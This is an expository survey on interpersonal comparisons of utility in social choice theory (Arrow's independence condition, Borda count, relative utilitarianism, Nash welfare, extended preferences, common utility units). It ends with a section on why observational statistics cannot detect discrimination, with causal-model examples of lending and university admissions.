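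Relative utilitarianism does something similar with cardinal utilities, adding them up after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. The three people in the earlier example had utilities of 9, 4 and 2 in x and 3, 5 and 3 in y. If we add an option z that gives everybody 0, person 1's rescaled utilities for x and y are 1 and 0.33, person 2's are 0.8 and 1, and person 3's are 0.67 and 1, so x wins by 2.47 to 2.33. Multiplying person 1's utilities by 0.1 reversed the ordinary utilitarian verdict, but it doesn't change this one because the rescaling cancels it.

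This method again violates independence. If z instead gives the three people utilities of 3, 4 and 2, each person has only two distinct utilities, which are rescaled to 0 and 1, and y now wins by 2 to 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who first derived relative utilitarianism from a set of axioms in 1999, presented their theorem as disproving the claim that comparability is necessary.

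Nash social welfare multiplies people's gains over a starting point, such as the status quo. If the status quo z gives everybody 0, the products are still 72 for x and 45 for y. Changing one person's unit still can't reverse their order, and changing her zero now leaves her gains unchanged, so this rule doesn't need comparable utilities either. But it does need information about z. If person 3's utility in the status quo were 1.5 instead of 0, her gains would be 0.5 in x and 1.5 in y, and y would win by 22.5 to 18. The rule is also less general than the other two. It makes sense only for options that leave nobody worse off than the starting point, since two losses would multiply to a positive number.

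These examples changed the prevailing view. Peter Hammond had stated the old claim flatly in 1976, but in a 2004 survey that Baccelli quotes, he and Marc Fleurbaey wrote that comparable utilities are welcome if we can get them but not a "sine qua non". Fleurbaey and Mongin say that we can blame the impossibility on either the lack of comparisons or independence, and that at first sight neither is the better candidate. On this view, comparisons are sufficient for social choice but not necessary.

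### How good is independence?

The counterexamples would matter little if independence were beyond question. The best practical argument for independence concerns spoilers, and *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) illustrates it with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries. 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked him last, Kasich would have won with 60%. Independence rules out any method whose ranking of Trump and Kasich depends on where voters place Rubio.

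Maskin thinks independence is stronger than this purpose requires. He proposes that the group's ranking of x and y may also depend on how many options each person places between them. This weaker condition still excludes the spoiler, because Rubio's supporters never place him between the other two. The Borda count, for example, puts Kasich ahead of Trump in both cases. But the condition permits the reversal in the five-person example, where two people first rank z between y and x and then rank it below both options. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies his condition and a few others, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike.

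He lets z count because its position is evidence about strength of preference, a familiar argument that he makes exact. Suppose we know nothing that distinguishes the three options in advance. Then a person's expected utility gap between x and y is larger if z lies between them than if it doesn't. If her three utilities are independent draws from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the expected gap is a half when z lies between x and y and a quarter when it doesn't. This argument works for choosing a voting rule before anyone knows what the options will be, but it is much less convincing once the options are known. If z is nearly identical to x, a person who ranks y, z, x may care no more about the choice between y and x than one who ranks y, x, z.

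Rankings alone can even force a group to respond to strength of preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin revive an example by the economist David Mayston, whose work on this had gone largely unnoticed. Person 1 ranks x, z, w, y and person 2 ranks w, y, x, z. Suppose the group considers x and y equally good. Both people prefer x to z and w to y, so by Pareto and transitivity the group must rank w above z. Yet the two people disagree about w and z just as they do about y and x, with person 1 preferring x to y and z to w, and person 2 preferring the reverse. The difference is that z and w lie between x and y in person 1's ranking and outside them in person 2's. That information is entirely ordinal, and a rule that ignores it does so because of independence or neutrality.

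Arrow also defended independence with an example about bread and wine. If all the wine is destroyed, he thought, wine-lovers should not get extra bread to make up for it, because tastes for unattainable things should not count. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept this but deny that it justifies independence. The example supports ignoring people's taste for wine once the wine is gone. Independence also requires us, when comparing two divisions of the bread and wine we do have, to ignore what people think of all the other possible divisions.

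A more worrying objection is that the Borda count rewards lying. If the two people's true ranking is y, x, z, then x wins when they vote honestly, but they can make y win by pretending to rank z second. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, is not very concerned about this. In his earlier models, strategic voting made the option with the largest sum of utilities win more often under every common voting rule he had studied, because options with broad support attract more strategic votes than options with a few passionate supporters and many enemies. He also argues that once people vote strategically, rules that formally satisfy independence no longer satisfy it in practice. The possibility of lying is therefore a weak reason to insist on independence, at least in elections.

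### Preferences in place of utilities

Fleurbaey thinks economists have defined the informational basis of a rule too narrowly, as the utility comparisons it may use. He would also include any information the rule may use about people's preferences over other options, their responsibilities and what is feasible. More information of these kinds can achieve what economists had expected comparable utilities to achieve.

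In his example, Ann and Brian share 11 units each of two goods, which we can call loaves and bottles.

| | Allocation x | Allocation y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets | 4 loaves, 6 bottles | 5 loaves, 7 bottles |
| Brian gets | 7 loaves, 5 bottles | 6 loaves, 4 bottles |
| Ann's utility | 20 | 24 |
| Brian's utility | 24 | 20 |

Going by the utilities, x and y look equally good, with the two people trading places. Now suppose both of them value a bottle as much as three loaves. Counted in loaves, their shares in x are worth 22 each. In y, Ann's share is worth 26 and Brian's 18, so Brian would rather have hers. If instead they both value a loaf as much as three bottles, they consider their shares in y equal, and in x Ann would rather have Brian's. The utilities in the table are consistent with either case, so independence requires the same verdict in both, even if we can compare utilities perfectly.

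The economist Elisha Pazner proposed a rule that can distinguish between the two stories. For each person, it finds the fraction of the total stock that she would consider just as good as what she gets. It then selects the allocation in which the lowest fraction is highest. When bottles are the more valuable good, the total stock of 11 loaves and 11 bottles is worth 44 loaves. Ann and Brian each get the equivalent of half the stock in x, but Brian gets only 41% in y, so x is better. When loaves are the more valuable good, y is better by the same margin. Since the rule depends only on which bundles each person finds equally good, stretching or shifting anyone's utility scale doesn't affect it. Fleurbaey and Mongin use this rule to show that a function of the kind Samuelson had in mind exists.

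The rule does compare Ann with Brian, but it compares the resources they have, valued by their own tastes. Brian might be miserable with his half and Ann delighted with hers. Fleurbaey suggests that we may want to ignore this difference. If people are responsible for how much satisfaction they get from a given share, a view he associates with John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, a society should respect their preferences but need not give more to those who are hard to please. On that view, we would leave utilities out even if we could measure and compare them. Depression is a hard case for this view, since people can hardly be held responsible for the misery it causes.

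Using preferences over other options raises another problem, because we have to say which other options count. In the five-person example, y beats x by 7 to 6 while z is available. If z becomes unavailable and we count only available options, x beats y by 3 to 2. We could keep counting z, but then our choice would depend on people's opinions of something they can't have. Fleurbaey shows that this problem is general. Under fairly broad conditions, a rule that respects Pareto and uses only non-comparable rankings runs into Arrow's theorem again if it both ignores preferences over unavailable options and keeps its ranking of two options the same whatever else is available.

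### Comparing something other than welfare

Baccelli accepts that the counterexamples refute the old claim as stated, but he thinks they also show that all of these rules put facts about one person on a common scale with facts about another. The Borda count compares ranks, treating a move up one place as equally important for everyone. Pazner's rule compares fractions of a stock of goods. Relative utilitarianism compares each gain with the distance between that person's worst and best options. In the example where z gives everybody 0, choosing x over y means that person 1 gains two-thirds of her range and the others lose a fifth and a third of theirs.

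Baccelli regards the last of these comparisons as a comparison of welfare, even though the scale is officially "non-comparable". Ratios between a person's own gains mean the same for everybody, whatever the units, and only independence prevents a rule from using them. Dropping independence therefore allows more comparisons. Arrow came to a similar view in 1967, when he wrote that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

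It follows that giving up independence and adding comparability are not really opposites, and Baccelli points out a third possibility. Suppose all utilities are positive and each person's has a meaningful zero, but there is no common unit. Then some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, including independence. Sen's proof for cardinal utilities fails here because it relied on changing person 1's utilities from 9 and 3 to 4 and 3, which requires both multiplying them and adding a constant. If only multiplication is allowed, her utility in x is always three times her utility in y.

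A rule can use that fact by multiplying people's utilities. Going from y to x triples person 1's utility, cuts person 2's by a fifth and cuts person 3's by a third. This multiplies the product by 3 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 1.6, so x is better. Under some further technical conditions, every possible rule multiplies utilities in this way, but it may first raise each person's utility to a positive power, which can differ from person to person. Squaring the utilities of persons 2 and 3, for instance, makes y better by 675 to 576.

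This result is less of an escape than it seems, because it depends heavily on where the zeros are set. Subtracting 1.5 from both of person 3's numbers makes y better, just as changing her status quo did under the Nash rule. A third option supplied the zero under that rule, but here the zero has to be part of what her utility means. A small loss to a person counts for more the closer she is to her zero, so the choice of zero largely determines how much she is protected. Someone who doubts that we can compare people's welfare will probably also doubt that we can set these zeros.

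Baccelli's revised claim is that any acceptable rule must compare either people's welfare or some other data about them. Fleurbaey and Hammond had already considered a similar claim and thought it might not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that a dictatorship compares only people's names, and his claim excludes such comparisons. He acknowledges a gap in his general argument, which covers only rules that first convert each person's utilities to a standard form, as the Borda count does with ranks. Some rules based on market equilibria don't work that way.

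The original claim is true for ordinal and cardinal utilities if we require independence and Arrow's other conditions, but it is false without independence, as the Borda count shows. The revised claim is probably true but weak. A rule that settles conflicts without always siding with the same person has to compare something about one person with something about another, but the claim doesn't specify what to compare, and the available measures can be bad. Suppose person 1's utility in z were −91 instead of 0. Her gain of 6 from x would then be a small part of her range, and relative utilitarianism would switch to y, by 2.94 to 2.47, even if nobody is proposing z.

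Lehtinen denies that voting rules contain interpersonal comparisons. In his view, comparisons concern people's utilities, which are the same whichever rule a group uses, and we should judge a rule by how often it chooses the option with the largest total utility. The five-person example partly supports him. If the three people have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for x, y and z, and the other two have 0, 10 and 5, the total is 47 for y and 30 for x, so the Borda count correctly chooses y. If the three have 10, 2 and 0 and the other two have 1, 3 and 2, the total is 32 for x and only 12 for y, but the rankings are the same, so the Borda count still chooses y. We can run the Borda count without comparing people's utilities, but a utilitarian has to compare them to tell which of these two situations she is in.

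## What an interpersonal comparison of utility could mean

Sen's framework shows which rules become possible once we can compare people's utilities, but it takes the comparisons as given. It doesn't explain how anyone could discover that, in the three-person example, person 1 gains six times as much from x as person 2 loses, or what would make that statement true. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes a 2004 survey in which Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond count this omission among the framework's "quite serious defects".

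### Robbins's objection

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins attacked an argument for redistribution that most English economists of his day accepted. They reasoned that the more income a person has, the less she values another pound, and that a rich person therefore values another pound less than a poor person does. Moving money from rich to poor would then raise total utility, provided it didn't reduce production much. Robbins objected that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the first is about one person's choices and the second compares two people's satisfactions.

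If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied, and there is nothing further to check. Robbins wrote that testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". He thought that if a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we might find the visitor hateful but could not prove him wrong.

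He objected to economists presenting a value judgement as a scientific finding, but he didn't want people to stop making such comparisons. He thought it convenient to assume that people in similar circumstances get similar satisfaction, and he believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender".

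The contrast between the two disagreements is slightly overstated, because asking A what she prefers also requires assumptions, for instance that she is sincere and isn't making a mistake. Still, a wrong claim about A's preferences will sooner or later conflict with something she chooses, whereas multiplying all of her utilities by ten changes no prediction about her choices.

### Imagining oneself in another person's place

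Arrow dismissed comparisons in 1951 but later tried to give them a meaning. His *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social*, the 2014 Spanish translation of a 1978 article, defends judgements of "extended sympathy", such as that it is better to be person 1 in x than person 2 in y. He treats these judgements as hypothetical choices. A sick person can prefer being well even if no cure exists, and we could test that preference if somebody invented one. Similarly, we could list everything that affects a person's satisfaction, including both the wine she has and her capacity to enjoy it. Someone else can prefer to have that capacity even though nobody can transfer it. Arrow reasons that if the list is complete, everybody must have the same utility function u. Person i's utility in x is then u(Gᵢ(x)), where Gᵢ(x) lists everything she has and is in x.

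This provides level comparability, and so a case for leximin. Arrow was uncomfortable with leximin because we expect future generations to be better off than we are, so favouring the worst-off would mean not saving for them. Most people think some saving is worthwhile if our descendants gain more than we lose, which is a judgement about the size of gains.

Arrow also doubted the comparisons themselves. Someone who lacks another person's inner qualities has never experienced what those qualities add to the enjoyment of a glass of wine, so she has to guess. Other judges may guess differently, but the construction works only if all judges agree. Arrow also felt, without being sure he could defend it, that reducing a person to a list of qualities denies her individuality.

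The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a related idea in 1953, which philosophers now call "extended preferences". *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) defines these roughly as preferences over situations whose description includes people's preferences. If a judge can also rank gambles over such situations, her ranking allows comparisons of the sizes of gains as well as levels. For example, if she were indifferent between being person 2 in x and a coin toss between being person 1 in y and person 2 in y, person 2's utility in x would be 4, halfway between the 3 and the 5 in the table.

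But whose extended preferences should we use? Some writers have argued that everyone's must be the same, because whatever makes people's preferences differ, such as upbringing or physiology, can be included in the descriptions of the lives they are ranking. Nothing is then left to make the rankings differ. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose a monk and a gourmet both compare the life of a monk with monkish tastes and the life of a gourmet with a gourmet's tastes. They are ranking the same two descriptions, each of which includes an upbringing, but the monk's own upbringing still influences how he ranks them.

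If judges disagree, we have to combine their rankings, and Arrow's problem returns. Suppose three judges consider what it would be like to be each of the three people in y. From best to worst, one ranks the positions 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1 and the last 3, 1, 2. A majority would then rather be person 1 than person 2, person 2 than person 3, and person 3 than person 1. *Aggregating extended preferences*, also by Greaves and Lederman, considers three ways out and recommends rules that violate independence. Under these rules, anyone who wanted comparisons in order to keep independence would have to give it up to get the comparisons.

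### What the evidence leaves open

In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002), the philosopher Christian List separates two claims that sceptics often treat as one. Comparisons are underdetermined if the evidence fits several incompatible ones, and indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact about which one is correct. Neither makes comparison impossible. He models his argument on the philosopher W. V. Quine's puzzle about translation. Speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary, either translation fits everything the speakers ever say. Translators still choose "rabbit" because it is simpler.

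List then asks how much we could learn about utility from the best imaginable evidence. A person's choices between options show how she ranks them, and her choices between lotteries also show the relative sizes of her own gains. Suppose we also had perfect instruments for facial expressions, heartbeat and brain activity, and their readings always agreed with people's choices. If persons 2 and 3 showed the same reaction to a change, the readings would fit the natural inference that they gained equally, but they would also fit the claim that person 2 gained ten times as much. If we multiply all her utilities by ten and assume that each unit affects the readings a tenth as much, we predict exactly the same readings.

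To make comparisons, we therefore have to assume that equal readings mean equal utilities. Some people might hold that this is a fact about human bodies and minds. Harsanyi defended the assumption as good scientific method, arguing that we have no grounds for positing a difference with no observable effect. A sceptic replies that science gives us no reason to assume anything about the matter. List thinks simplicity gives us a non-arbitrary way to decide, as it does in translation.

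The economist Yew-Kwang Ng relies on the same kind of assumption. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he defends comparisons using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, a concept from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If each such step counts equally, a person who notices finer differences has more steps between misery and bliss, so her ups and downs count for more. We could not use the instrument to find out whether they should.

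List's other solution, which doesn't need instruments, is to decide that certain states count equally for everyone, such as being deprived of basic goods and having as much of them as one could want. If the step from deprivation to plenty is equally large for everybody, preferences between lotteries give us unit comparability. If the two levels are also the same for everybody, we get full comparability. The arithmetic resembles relative utilitarianism, but the endpoints don't depend on which options are available. The goods needed to reach them can also differ between people, since a person who uses a wheelchair may need more to escape deprivation.

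Even a single such state gives each person a zero, and List reports that rankings plus a shared zero are enough to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. One rule that does so prefers the option with more people above zero and lets person 1 decide when the counts are equal. This rule barely escapes Arrow's theorem, since person 1 gets her way in the three-person example if all six utilities are above zero.

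List and Robbins agree that the evidence does not refute the visitor's claim about the superior caste. But the visitor now has to explain why people who react alike should feel so differently. Robbins would presumably call the preference for simple hypotheses another convention. Simplicity also gives less guidance when people react differently, because a calm person may feel less or may just show less.

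### Comparisons within limits

Rough comparisons of utility, which Sen called partial comparability, can still be useful. In the three-person example, x is better than y as long as each person's unit counts for less than three times as much as anyone else's. Adding another option to the example shows how tighter limits let us rank more pairs of options.

Another option, v, has utilities of 7, 6 and 3. Everyone is at least as well off in v as in y. Person 1 loses 2 units in a move from x to v, while the others gain 2 and 1, so v has the larger sum if all units count equally. But x has the larger sum if each of person 1's units counts for more than one and a half of anyone else's.

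| Largest ratio between two people's units | What we can conclude |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | v is better than x, and x is better than y |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | v and x are both better than y, but we cannot rank v against x |
| Above 3 | v is better than y, and we cannot rank x against either |

Narrowing the range lets us draw more conclusions and never reverses one. A range of exactly 1 gives unit comparability, and with no limit we can rank only pairs on which nobody's interests conflict. We can therefore assume less in an argument like List's. To choose x over y, we need only assume that the utilities behind equal readings differ by less than a factor of three, not that they are equal. The visitor would still object if person 2 belonged to his caste, because he would then count her loss as 10.

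In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) builds a similar model for levels. He uses an incomplete ranking of "psychophysical states", so we can say who is better off in some pairs of people but not in others. He thinks the model also fits our intuitions about comparing a person with her past or future self when her psychology has changed in between.

### A common unit derived from preferences

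Caradonna and Raines try to obtain comparable utilities from ordinary preferences between options, without lotteries, instruments or imagined lives. Their simplest example has two goods, say loaves and bottles. Person s has the utility function

uˢ = (number of loaves) + vˢ(number of bottles),

where vˢ can differ from person to person. Economists call such a function quasilinear. An extra loaf always adds exactly 1 to anybody's utility, however many loaves or bottles they already have. So a gain of 4 means the same for everyone, namely a gain worth four loaves. If going from one bottle to four is worth four loaves to Ann and two to Ben, Ann's gain is twice Ben's.

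The general definition replaces the loaf with any systematic way of changing an option. Let φₜ(x) be option x with t units of some "virtual commodity" added. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding t units and then t′ must be the same as adding t + t′ at once. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every option x and every feasible amount t. It doesn't have to be a physical good. Increasing everything in a bundle by the same percentage qualifies too. Caradonna and Raines call a group's utilities comparable if one such commodity serves as a unit for everybody. They don't claim that the numbers measure what people feel, only that a planner can consistently treat them as amounts of the same thing.

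Such a unit always exists for a single person, and choosing it fixes her utility function up to an added constant. Several people share a common unit only if, subject to a technical condition, there is a small change at every option that raises everyone's utility at the same rate. No common unit exists if the options are all the ways of dividing a fixed pie among people who care only about their own slices, because no change benefits everybody. The theory also needs a continuous range of options, so we couldn't apply it to the three-person table without knowing what x and y are and which other options surround them.

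Caradonna and Raines then prove that d'Aspremont and Gevers's derivation of the utilitarian sum from comparable gains still works when a rule has to handle only utilities with a common unit. The earlier theorem assumed that gains were comparable, and here the common unit gives a reason to think they are.

The definition doesn't give a reason to count everyone's units equally. Suppose Ann has a hundred loaves and Ben has one. In the quasilinear example, moving a loaf from Ann to Ben leaves the sum unchanged, so the planner has no reason to do it. The definition would also accept as a unit a package of one loaf for Ann and two for Ben. Measured in these packages, Ben's utilities are half as large, so moving a loaf from Ben to Ann raises the sum. Using one loaf for each person as the unit seems fairer, but the definition doesn't require it.

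### Three rules and three units

The same freedom explains why familiar rules disagree. Harsanyi added up the utilities that people's choices between lotteries reveal, but didn't determine their weights. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, and Nash welfare multiplies people's gains over a starting point. Caradonna and Raines show that all three rules add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit.

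Suppose Ann and Ben will both receive the same prize, which is £0, £50 or £100. Ann considers a certain £50 as good as an 80% chance of £100 and otherwise nothing. Ben, who likes to gamble, considers it only as good as a 40% chance of £100. If we set each person's utility at 0 for £0 and 1 for £100, £50 has a utility of 0.8 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. What chance of £100 should they together consider as good as a certain £50?

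| One unit is | Resulting rule | Chance of £100 equal to a certain £50 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of probability moved from £0 to £100 | Relative utilitarianism | 60% |
| The same percentage increase in the chances of £50 and of £100 | Nash welfare, starting from £0 | about 57% |
| A fixed amount of probability moved from £0 to £50 | Weighted sum, with Ben's utility counted double | about 53% |

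In the last row, one unit for each person is the utility gained by moving one percentage point of probability from £0 to £50. This move adds 0.008 to Ann's utility and 0.004 to Ben's, so Ben's utility has to count double. If the actual chance of £100 is 55%, the weighted sum favours the gamble and the other two rules favour the £50.

For groups with sufficiently varied preferences, Caradonna and Raines prove that every common unit is of one of these kinds or a mixture of them. A planner therefore cannot, for example, add up the square roots of such utilities and claim to be using a common unit. But preferences don't determine which of the permitted units to use, and Caradonna and Raines say that the planner needs further economic or ethical considerations to choose one. So measurement doesn't replace Robbins's value judgement, because choosing the unit still requires one.

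### Why not money?

Money seems an obvious basis for comparing people's utilities. A person's money-metric utility is the income she would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as she is now. Economists often add up these amounts in cost-benefit analysis, although Paul Samuelson called the practice a "perversion".

Caradonna and Raines construct a case in which it reverses a decision about taxes. Three households buy two goods, each priced at 1. Reform A raises the price of the first good, reform B raises the price of the second, and both bring in the same revenue. The money measure uses reference prices at which the first good costs twice as much as the second. The common unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, so a household's loss in that unit is roughly the fractional fall in its standard of living. All losses are first-order estimates.

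| Household | Income | Share spent on first good | Loss from A, common unit | Loss from B, common unit | Loss from A, money measure | Loss from B, money measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Total, before rounding | | | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 1.31 |

Reform A ranks higher on the common unit, while B ranks higher on the money measure. At current prices the two reforms cost the households the same amount of money in total, so the rankings depend on how each measure adjusts those costs. The common unit divides a household's loss by its income, which reduces the weight of the richer third household. The money measure uses reference prices that make the first good expensive, so it gives extra weight to households that like that good, and the third household likes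 it most.

Caradonna and Raines call the sum of money measures incoherent, since no common unit could produce those three sets of numbers. That is a good reason to distrust it as a sum of comparable utilities, but it doesn't show that A is the better reform. The alternative treats a 1% fall in living standards as an equally large loss for rich and poor households, and somebody who cares especially about poverty could reject that assumption.

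### Happiness, preferences or capabilities

So far "utility" has stood for several different things. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that we have to decide what to compare before asking whether we can compare it. In 1951 the economist Arthur Pigou complained, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, that some of his colleagues used "utility" for both satisfaction and strength of desire. The two can differ, because people sometimes want things that disappoint them. Ann may be willing to give up four loaves for her extra bottles and then not enjoy the wine.

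If utility means happiness, facial expressions and brain activity are relevant evidence, and List's argument applies. If utility means the satisfaction of preferences, this evidence matters only as a clue to what people want. Broome argues that we could not compare people's well-being if their preferences were our only source of information about it. Since he thinks we can make such comparisons, he concludes that there must be other sources.

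Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what a person is able to do and be, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or taking part in public life. Rawls compared resources such as income, which he called primary goods. Two people with the same income have equal amounts of one primary good, but if one of them cannot walk and the buses have no ramps, their capabilities differ. A measure of happiness might miss that difference if the person who cannot walk has a cheerful temperament.

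As List notes, comparing incomes or access to health care raises only practical difficulties, and any comparable standard that matters for welfare can replace utility in Sen's framework. The difficulty is then in choosing the standard. If Ann can do everything Ben can and more, her capabilities are greater on any reasonable view. But if only Ann can read and only Ben can walk, we need weights to compare them, and people will disagree about the weights. We could again accept only the conclusions that hold for every reasonable set of weights.

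When the numbers in the table represent preferences, the Pareto condition requires the group to follow unanimous preferences. If capabilities replace utility, the condition instead requires the group to choose whatever gives everyone greater capabilities, even if every member would prefer something else.

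## What statistics alone cannot show about discrimination

Everything two people choose can be consistent with conflicting claims about how much each of them gains. Claims about discrimination have a similar problem. Suppose a university accepts 60% of applicants from one religious group and 30% from another. Whether an applicant's religion affects her chances depends on what causes the gap, and very different explanations can fit the same records.

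Let A be a person's group, X her features, Y the outcome that a decision-maker wants to predict, and R the decision or score. An observational criterion uses only the joint distribution of these four variables, and collecting more records only gives a more precise estimate of that distribution. We can therefore prove that no observational criterion can detect some kind of discrimination by finding two situations with the same joint distribution, one with that discrimination and one without.

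### One set of records, several explanations

A hypothetical university has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups. In the first group, 300 applicants have taken an advanced course, compared with 150 in the second. The university accepts everyone who has taken the course and nobody else.

Religion may affect who takes the course because schools prefer pupils from the first group. Or schools may ignore religion, but the applicants may have grown up in two towns that differ in both religion and schooling.

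| | Northern town | Southern town |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Share in the first group | 75% | 25% |
| Share with the course | 75% | 15% |

Within each town, religion and the course are unrelated. Three-quarters of the first group come from the north, so 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 15% = 60% of them have the course. In the second group the share is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% = 30%. Without the towns, the records are the same as in the first world.

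Now suppose we could change people's religion before they went to school without changing their towns. In the first world, 60% of applicants would get in if they all belonged to the first group, and 30% if they all belonged to the second. In the second world, 45% would get in either way.

Recording the towns is not enough. Religion might determine where families settle, and the town might then determine who takes the course. All the frequencies, including those for the towns, could be the same as before, yet changing a family's religion before it settled would again change the acceptance rate by 30 points. To rule this out, we need to know something else, such as whether people chose their religion before or after their town. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) note that one distribution usually fits several causal stories.

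### Two lenders with the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues constructed a more elaborate pair of scenarios to show the limits of their own criterion, equalized odds. This criterion requires a score to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. In the scenarios, group membership A is 1 or −1, and the two groups are the same size. The outcome Y is 1 for people who repay a loan and −1 for people who default. In both scenarios, about 88% of people with A = 1 and 12% of people with A = −1 repay.

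In Scenario I, a person's financial record F is her repayment outcome Y plus random noise, and her group A is further evidence about whether she will repay. The most accurate score is A + F. Two applicants who both have a record of 0 can therefore score 1 and −1 purely because of their groups. These scores correspond to an 88% and a 12% chance of repaying.

In Scenario II, group affects income, and the chance of repaying depends only on income. The most accurate score is income itself.

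Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of income so that each group's scores have the same distribution as in Scenario I. In both scenarios, a person with score s repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), regardless of group. The joint frequencies of group, score and outcome are therefore identical, so no observational test can distinguish a lender who marks people down for their group from one who looks only at income. Seeing the features doesn't help either, because the income figures in one scenario match the sums A + F in the other.

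Both scores fail equalized odds. In Scenario I the corrected score is F, so the lender stops using the applicant's group. But in Scenario II the corrected score is income minus A, so the lender starts using the applicant's group, and two people with the same income now get different scores if they belong to different groups.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use the example to prove that no observational criterion can, in general, detect illegitimate influence of group on a score. If income is a legitimate reason for a decision, such influence is present in Scenario I but not in Scenario II. They acknowledge that the match between the two scenarios depends on effects cancelling exactly. If we assume that such coincidences don't happen, an assumption called faithfulness, the frequencies can rule out some causal explanations.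 They argue in reply that people who design scores often create cancellations on purpose. The example of the two towns is harder to dismiss because it needs no coincidence.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the first world of the religion example, the arrows run from religion to the course and from the course to acceptance. The course is a mediator because religion affects acceptance through it. In the second world, arrows run from the town to both religion and the course, which makes the town a confounder.

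A full causal model also has an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some background factors. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of R after setting A to a as P(R | do(A = a)). This can differ from P(R | A = a), the frequency of R among people who already have that value. For the first group in the second world, P(R | do(A = a)) is 45% and P(R | A = a) is 60%.

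Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates with medical examples. The first level is about association, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. The second is about intervention, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache, which depends on what would have happened if I hadn't taken it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a theorem that, in almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to answer questions at the second and third levels.

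Experiments can answer the second kind of question but often not the third. Suppose a researcher puts men's and women's names on applications at random, and half of the applications in each group succeed. The name might never matter, or it might decide every case, with half of the applications succeeding only under a woman's name and the other half only under a man's. The results would look the same either way, because each application goes out under only one name.

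*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes three steps for calculating a counterfactual from a causal model. First we infer a person's background factors from what we know about her (abduction). Then we change the variable we are asking about (action). Finally we recalculate everything that depends on that variable, keeping her background factors the same (prediction).

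### Four tests of one rating

Suppose a university rates applicants by the formula

rating = essay mark + 5 × maths courses − 4 × applicants per place in the chosen department.

The formula doesn't mention sex, but sex affects all three features. Examiners see each applicant's first name and take 6 points off essays with a woman's name. Schools steer girls away from maths, so each takes two fewer courses than she would have taken as a boy. Women also tend to prefer departments with one more applicant per place, and everyone who takes one fewer maths course ends up applying to a department with one more applicant per place. With A = 1 for women and 0 for men, and names that always reveal sex, the equations are:

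- essay mark = writing ability − 6A
- maths courses = interest in maths − 2A
- applicants per place = other preferences + A − maths courses

Maria has an essay mark of 64 and has taken three maths courses, and her department has six applicants per place. Her rating is 64 + 15 − 24 = 55. Working backwards, we find that her writing ability is 70, her interest in maths is 5 and her other preferences come to 8. If we set A to 0 and recalculate, her essay mark would be 70, she would have taken five maths courses and her department would have three applicants per place, so her rating would be 83.

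The gap of 28 points has four parts. Six points come from the examiners, 10 from the missing maths courses and 4 from Maria's own preference among departments. The missing courses add another 8 by pushing her towards a more crowded department. The main causal criteria differ in which parts they count as objectionable.

Kilbertus and colleagues define two causal fairness criteria, one of which rules out proxy discrimination. A proxy is a variable that a person's group affects and that we think should not influence the decision, such as a first name. A rating R has no proxy discrimination if P(R | do(proxy = p)) is the same for every value p. Maria's rating fails this test because changing the name on an application changes the rating by 6 points. The university can't fix this by hiding names from whoever calculates the rating, since the formula doesn't use them and the essay marks already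 reflect them. A fairer formula has to use the name to add 6 points back to essays with women's names.

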